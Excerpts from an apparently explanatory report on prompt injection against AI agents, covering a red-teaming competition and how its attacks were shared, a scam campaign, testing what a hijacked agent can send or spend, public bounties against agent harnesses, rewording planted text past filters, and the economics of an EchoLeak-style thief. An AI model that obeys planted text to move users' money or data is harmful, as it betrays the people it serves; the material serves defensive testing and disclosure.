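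Sharing between companies is less consistent. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Only the British and American government AI institutes received the full set. The transfer results suggest that a developer would learn a lot from attacks on a stronger rival, because those are the most likely to work on its own models too. Developers have reason to hesitate, because attackers could use any text that still works. The organisers published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. A government institute that holds the full set could describe a new method to developers without sharing the wording.

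Hosts can then remove the page and close the account. Zscaler published the eleven web addresses used in the two campaigns it found and the ten GitHub repositories linked to them, so other defenders can block them. The scammer would lose the repositories and the sites' search ranking, but might rebuild the sites quickly with AI, since SC Media notes that the scam's code has the heavy commenting typical of AI-written programs. Losing a payment account would probably hurt the scammer more than losing the ten repositories.

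### What a hijacked agent can still deliver

Testers can measure what an attacker would gain from a successful injection by replacing the model with a script that uses every tool the agent has to move as much money and data as possible to an account the testers control. Suppose the script can send out 4,000 emails before the new limits and none afterwards, or spend $2,000 before and $20 afterwards. The defenders then know how much an attacker could still gain from any future text, whatever its wording. Testing only whether the agent obeys covers just the wording the testers tried. The testers should also try destinations on the approved list, since the limits around Copilot and GitHub's agent failed there.

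Contests in which people attack whole products can help find the gaps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty, run by Gray Swan, for indirect injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Attackers in the bounty have to get past the permissions and filters as well as the model.

Testers should separately measure how long a planted text keeps working after it is caught. They can write a harmless template, report it through the normal route, and check every few hours whether each product still follows it. They should also try reworded versions, because an attacker can get past a filter that stops only the exact phrase by rewording it for a few cents.

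Suppose the thief's emails reach 100 mailboxes a day and 1% succeed, bringing in $500 a day. The $10,000 text pays for itself after 20 days. EchoLeak stayed open for about four months after Aim Labs reported it, long enough for this thief to collect $60,000. If every provider blocks the text after five days, the thief earns $2,500 and loses $7,500. But if the providers that block it serve only half of those mailboxes, the thief keeps earning $250 a day from the rest and breaks even 30 days later, so the time that matters is how long the slowest provider takes to block the text.
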